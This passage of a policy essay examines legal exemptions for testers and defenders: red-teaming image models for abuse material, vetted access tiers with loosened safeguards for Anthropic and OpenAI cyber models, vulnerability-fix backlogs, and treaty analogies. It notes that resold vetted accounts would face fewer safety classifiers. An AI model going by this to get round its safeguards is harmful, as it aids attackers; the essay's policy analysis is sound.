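American developers face a similar obstacle, with less prospect of relief. Riana Pfefferkorn, a legal scholar who has studied AI-generated abuse images, says in Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that testers work "with one hand tied behind their backs" while the people they guard against do not. Some states, including Arkansas, exempt adversarial testing from their own possession laws, but they cannot exempt anyone from the stricter federal laws, so a tester who follows state law could still face a federal charge.

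US federal law on purely synthetic images is in one respect narrower than British law. In 2002, the Supreme Court struck down a ban on virtual material that involved no real child. Congress replaced it with a statute that covers computer-generated images only if they are legally obscene, according to Traverse Legal's *Is AI-Generated CSAM Illegal?*. This limit does little to reassure testers, who can't know before running a test whether the output will be obscene or resemble a real child.

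Developers can reduce the danger by removing sexual and abusive images from the training data, but Tech Policy Press warns that this may not be enough to stop a model from producing abuse images. Someone would still have to test the model. In *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI*, the Tech Coalition, an industry group, advises companies to imitate real offenders' methods "while remaining within applicable legal boundaries". These two instructions conflict in the tests that would be most informative.

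Pfefferkorn wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbour, a law that would let companies run such tests without fear of prosecution. She repeated the call in *The New York Times* after a scandal over sexual images made with xAI's chatbot Grok. According to Newser, she compared AI testers to security researchers, whom the Justice Department moved to protect only in 2022, after major Russian hacks. The British approach is more cautious because officials choose each tester, whereas a safe harbour would protect any company that met its terms. The British approach also takes more administrative work, which may be one reason it is not yet running.

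### A measurable loss and an unmeasured one

The EU rules interrupted work that was already under way. NCMEC had years of earlier reports to compare with, so it could measure a loss within three weeks and use the figure in its campaign. The laws on abuse images kept developers from ever making testing routine, so there is no earlier level of testing to compare with and there are no statistics on the flaws that testing might have found.

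This probably helps explain why the EU acted faster. Its exemption took effect just over seven months after Facebook switched off its tools. In Britain, the IWF found offenders sharing a guide to making abuse images with a mainstream AI model in March 2023, but the government did not announce the wider testing defence until 32 months later. The comparison is rough, since letting companies resume an old practice is simpler than deciding who may produce images that are otherwise illegal.

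Britain may eventually be able to estimate some of what earlier tests could have caught, if the first authorised testers examine models already on the market and count the serious failures. The more they find, the more the delay probably mattered, though a low number would suggest that developers managed fairly well without such tests.

Measuring the loss does not guarantee a lasting fix, however. When the EU exemption came up for renewal in 2026, members of the European Parliament had NCMEC's figures on the reports lost during the first gap, but they still let the exemption lapse. They disagreed about how much companies should be allowed to search private communications, and the figures could not settle that question.

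## Exemptions for defenders and inspectors

Britain's planned testing defence would keep the ban on abuse images but exempt approved testers. AI developers make a similar exception when they give vetted security teams a model with fewer safeguards. The conventions on chemical and biological weapons have likewise, for decades, permitted work on protection against the weapons they ban.

### Differential access

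*Asymmetry by Design* uses "differential access" to mean shaping who gets AI with advanced hacking skills so that defenders gain more than attackers. It describes three approaches. Under "Promote Access", which suits lower-risk capabilities, the developer opens a tool to everyone and encourages important defenders to adopt it. Under "Manage Access", the developer controls distribution and gives some defenders priority. Under "Deny by Default", which is for the most dangerous capabilities, only selected defenders get access. The choice depends on what the model can do, the defender's role, and how mature the defender's security work is.

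All three approaches give defenders some access, so a developer that withheld a dangerous model from everyone would not be following any of them. A developer can also move a model between approaches. Anthropic started close to Deny by Default with its Mythos models in April 2026 and had moved towards Manage Access by October.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists the first outsiders to get Mythos Preview: eleven launch partners, including Microsoft, Apple, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It argued that the partners' systems made up a very large share of what attackers could target. That is a good reason to start with big companies, because a repair to Windows or Linux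 protects millions of people who never use the model.

The drawback was that Anthropic decided who counted as important. Organisations spent two months lobbying it for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reported that the organisations added in June included power, water, healthcare and communications companies.

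In October, Anthropic moved to a system of applications. Its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that security teams can apply for one of three tiers with looser safeguards: Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access. Glasswing's members move into Specialized Access. According to an Anthropic help page, all three tiers now include Mythos, so they differ in what the safeguards let through. Companies that use the API or an enterprise plan can apply for any tier. Independent researchers, volunteer maintainers and bug bounty hunters can apply for Defense Access.

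Users give up some confidentiality in return. An earlier version of the rules, from when the programme covered only Opus and Sonnet, required customers to let Anthropic retain their data. A company that normally had its data deleted could set up a separate workspace for security work. Retention presumably lets Anthropic review an account's past requests if it suspects misuse.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

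OpenAI announced a similar plan a week after Glasswing began. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described it as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them, with identity checks and monitoring. OpenAI aimed to admit thousands of individuals, far more than Anthropic did at first.

The programme is now part of a product called Daybreak and has two tiers, which OpenAI describes as follows:

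| | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| Intended work | Malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | Authorised attacks on systems, controlled research into flaws |
| Open to individual applicants | Yes | No |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| Specialised cyber models | None | GPT-5.6 Cyber, and GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval |

OpenAI has made a stolen login less useful. Individuals must pass an identity check and use hardware security keys, according to OpenAI's troubleshooting page. In a company, the looser safeguards are off by default, and an administrator chooses which staff or projects get them. GPT-6 Cyber accepts API requests only from approved internet addresses. Members may not resell their access or build it into a product for customers.

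However, the tiers don't quite match the work. OpenAI recommends Blue for incident response, but a Blue user who wants fewer refusals has to use a model older than GPT-6.2 Astra. An investigator who needs fewer refusals from the newest model has to qualify for the tier meant for attacking systems.

### Whether access leads to repairs

Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws its models have found in open-source software. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck sorted the 7,349 entries listed on 2 November, and Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives the results:

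| Status | Entries |
|---|---|
| Reported to the software's maintainers but not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that the ledger gained only 15 fixes between early September and early November, while Anthropic's total count of findings grew by 11,813.

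The ledger's count of fixes is probably too low. On the dashboard that accompanies the ledger, Anthropic (2026) counts 629 patched flaws out of 5,087 reported. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, noticed the same mismatch in September, when the dashboard listed 421 patched flaws and the ledger 202. By the dashboard's count, maintainers patched 208 more flaws over the next two months.

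Even at 208 patches every two months, maintainers would need about three and a half years to fix the 4,458 unfixed flaws that Anthropic has reported. Many of the reports are recent, so the pace may pick up. But for each flaw that maintainers patched in that two-month period, Anthropic's models found 57 more candidate flaws.

There are backlogs at several stages. By 2 November, security firms hired by Anthropic had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates. They confirmed 6,009 of those they reviewed, but maintainers had received reports on just 1,862 through this route. Anthropic sent another 3,225 directly to maintainers and warns that these may include false positives.

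When senders don't check their reports, maintainers have to, and many maintainers are volunteers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. VulnCheck counted 34 that were public. The curl project had assessed 25 of these, rejecting 19 and confirming six as low-severity flaws.

Anthropic's figure of 94.2% for the share of findings that are real, which VulnCheck doubts, covers only findings that the security firms reviewed. It also includes real flaws that someone else had already reported, so it is compatible with a large number of duplicates. Curl's experience is better evidence of what happens without that review, although it is only one project. Maintainers also can't rely on the model's severity ratings to decide which reports to read first. As of September, among flaws rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude had rated 91.5% as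 high or critical, and maintainers 51.3%.

The ledger also leaves out much of Glasswing's work. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Glasswing* that it excludes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own software. Glasswing had verified at least 129,000 flaws in all by October, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Anthropic wrote in an early progress report that one Palo Alto Networks release had over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before.

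Vetted access seems to lead to repairs most readily when the organisation that gets the model also owns the code and employs people to fix it. In open-source software, barring one more team from searching for flaws probably prevents fewer repairs than the number of findings suggests. Denying maintainers AI that could check reports and draft patches would do more harm. Anthropic (2026) conceded in October that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

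Attackers have no such queue, because one working flaw may be enough. But so far VulnCheck has found evidence that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 published flaws it credits to Anthropic.

### Who is left out

Glasswing's first list included few small organisations. Some can now benefit without applying, because Anthropic has started to build Mythos into existing security products, as its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes. A hospital that buys such a product gets whatever functions its maker includes. Teams that use Claude inside another company's app can apply for the two lower tiers if the app supports the programme, but Anthropic does not offer Specialized Access that way.

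Individuals cannot apply for Daybreak Red, although OpenAI has made some exceptions. The rule is understandable, since a company is easier to identify and has more to lose. But many independent researchers test systems for a living and may be as skilled as the staff of an approved firm.

The *Financial Times* reported in June that NATO and ENISA had received access to Mythos. But foreign organisations depend on the American government as well as the developer for access, and after the export order they had to wait longer than some US organisations for Mythos 5.

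These programmes are poorly suited to inspectors of AI models, because the tiers are for people who use a model to protect other systems. In June, Anthropic listed safety testers among the groups it wanted to add next. Three months later, it reportedly released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving the model to AISI.

The hardest case is an organisation that needs access during an attack. The Record reported that Hugging Face got into OpenAI's programme only after the July break-in. Applicants to Daybreak may have to describe their security work and prove their identity, and OpenAI does not promise a decision by any deadline. An administrator then has to turn on the access. This process might be acceptable before a planned audit, but the attack on Hugging Face lasted five days.

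Organisations can apply in advance, but those that think of doing so are probably better prepared anyway. A victim without access could hire an incident-response firm that has it, since OpenAI lets approved users work on other people's systems with explicit authorisation. Governments could also arrange permanent access for their national response teams, which could then help victims who lack it.

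### Where attackers get their AI

Criminals can get AI capabilities without applying to any of these programmes. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It explained that attackers combine widely available hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

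Defenders wrote much of the software so that authorised testers could run AI agents against their own networks, but attackers now run it against other people's. Attackers reportedly used one such program, Artex, to break into the European Commission in October. The agents work fast, search exhaustively and cost little, though for now they are also easy to detect.

The finding supports the complaint that restrictions on hosted models hamper defenders while attackers go elsewhere. Two months earlier, an NCSC official had warned that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). This was partly because automated defences were not mature enough to rely on, which no exemption can fix.

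But the NCSC also found that attackers were not exploiting new kinds of weakness, and that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. We would expect this if the restrictions were keeping the strongest models away from most attackers, but it doesn't prove that they were, because attackers who can get in through a forgotten password don't need Mythos.

The agency did not say how many attackers used open models and how many bought access, or which hosted models the resellers offered. Which models they offered matters for exemptions because the buyer of a vetted account would have fewer safety classifiers to get past than the buyer of an ordinary one.

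### Chemical weapons: an exemption with limits

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans its members from making or keeping chemical weapons but lets them use toxic chemicals for "protective purposes". A laboratory may need real nerve agent to find out whether a gas mask, detector or antidote works. Laboratories that analyse inspectors' samples also need small amounts for reference.

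The tightest limits apply to a list called Schedule 1, which includes sarin, VX and mustard gas:

| What is limited | Maximum |
|---|---|
| Total a country may hold at any time, for all permitted purposes | 1 tonne |
| Total it may acquire in a year | 1 tonne |
| Largest reaction vessel at its main production facility | 100 litres |
| All vessels there above 5 litres, combined | 500 litres |
| Output of one additional facility for protective work | 10 kg a year |
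| Output of a research, medical or pharmaceutical laboratory that need not be declared | Under 100 g a year |

Members must declare their production facilities and report each year on what they made and used. A country must declare a new main facility at least 180 days before production starts. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons visit the declared facilities and check the quantities. A member may transfer these chemicals only to another member, which may not pass them on. Both generally have to give 30 days' notice.

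A tonne is small by military standards, since Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention. But it is far more than a terrorist needs. The Aum Shinrikyo cult killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995 with a few litres of impure sarin. The limit does much to stop an army from rearming under cover of research, but preventing theft depends on guards and locks.

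Nobody has publicly shown that the best-known violations came from facilities declared for protective work. International investigators concluded that Syria used sarin after joining the convention in 2013, and they never accepted its declaration of its chemical programme as complete. Britain blamed Russia for the 2018 Salisbury poisoning with a Novichok nerve agent, a type not on Schedule 1 at the time. Routine inspections can check whether declared laboratories stay within their limits but can't find secret ones.

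### Biological weapons: an exemption without inspection

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans biological agents in types and quantities "that have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It sets no numerical limits and has no inspectorate. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

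The Soviet Union joined the treaty but expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation that developed vaccines and other medical products. The wider programme employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a violation but had no right to inspect the site. Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, 17 years after the treaty took effect.

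A limit in kilograms would have done little good, because a small sample of bacteria can soon grow into a large stock. Inspectors might have noticed production equipment far too large for the vaccines a site was supposed to make. Negotiators spent years on a system of declarations and visits, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that the system would not catch cheats and would expose companies' secrets and its own defensive research. The first objection has some force, because the Soviet Union could have left its worst sites undeclared, but inspections would still have made a programme of that size harder and riskier to hide.

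AI can resemble either case. An account on a hosted model is more like a supply of sarin, because the host can contain the damage from misuse by measuring how much someone uses and cutting them off. Model weights are more like bacteria, because one stolen copy can become a thousand, and a limit on use can't restrain someone who has the weights.

### Choices in designing an exemption

An exemption can depend on who someone is or on what they are doing. The Wassenaar exemptions for reporting flaws mostly depend on purpose, so nobody has to join a list before sending a warning. Daybreak and Anthropic's programme examine both the applicant and the intended work. Judging by purpose is fairer, because identity checks favour established organisations, but purpose is harder to verify before the work begins.

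A quick approval is easier to justify if it unlocks only the capabilities the job requires. Hugging Face needed a model to read a log, not to write exploits. A host could approve log analysis within an hour on modest evidence and reserve slower checks for exploit writing. It could also give responders access that expires after a week unless they complete the full application.

Someone has to check how people use the exemption. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors work for an international body rather than for the laboratory or its government. AI developers, by contrast, write the rules, choose who qualifies and monitor how they use the exemption, while also selling the service. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer is turning away deserving applicants or overlooking abuse by important customers. It would help if developers regularly published figures on applications,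 refusals, waiting times and accounts closed for misuse, and let an outside auditor examine a sample of decisions.

Closer monitoring also has a drawback for defenders. An investigator whose logs contain credentials, as Hugging Face's did, may reasonably prefer an unmonitored open-weight model to a hosted model whose provider keeps the data.

### Exemptions as a way in for attackers

The most serious objection to any exemption is that the people a ban targets will use the exemption too. A spy can found a security company, and a criminal can bribe an employee of a real one. The Soviet programme is strong evidence for this worry, because its managers could present weapons work as vaccine research. In AI, outsiders got into a Mythos model in April, the same month Anthropic released it to its first partners.

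Larger programmes are also more likely to leak. Suppose each approved account has a 0.1% chance per year of falling into the wrong hands, independently of the others:

| Approved accounts | Chance of at least one leak in a year |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5% |
| 200 | 18% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

The 0.1% figure is invented, but a host that approves thousands of accounts should expect some to leak. The harm from a leak depends on how much the account can do that a cheap open-weight model can't, and on how long the host takes to notice. An attacker gains very little from an account that only allows malware analysis, but a single leaked account that lets a model like Mythos write exploits for days could do more harm than many honest members prevent. This is a good reason to keep the top tier small, even if the lower tiers are open to almost any plausible defender.

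The evidence doesn't support abolishing exemptions. A ban on all protective work in 1975 would have stopped vaccine research in countries that obeyed it, and the Soviet Union was already breaking the treaty it had signed. The attackers described by the NCSC had open models and resold accounts, so closing the vetted programmes would not have affected most of them. No published evidence shows how many people have tried to enter those programmes under false pretences or how many succeeded, and only Anthropic and OpenAI are likely to know.
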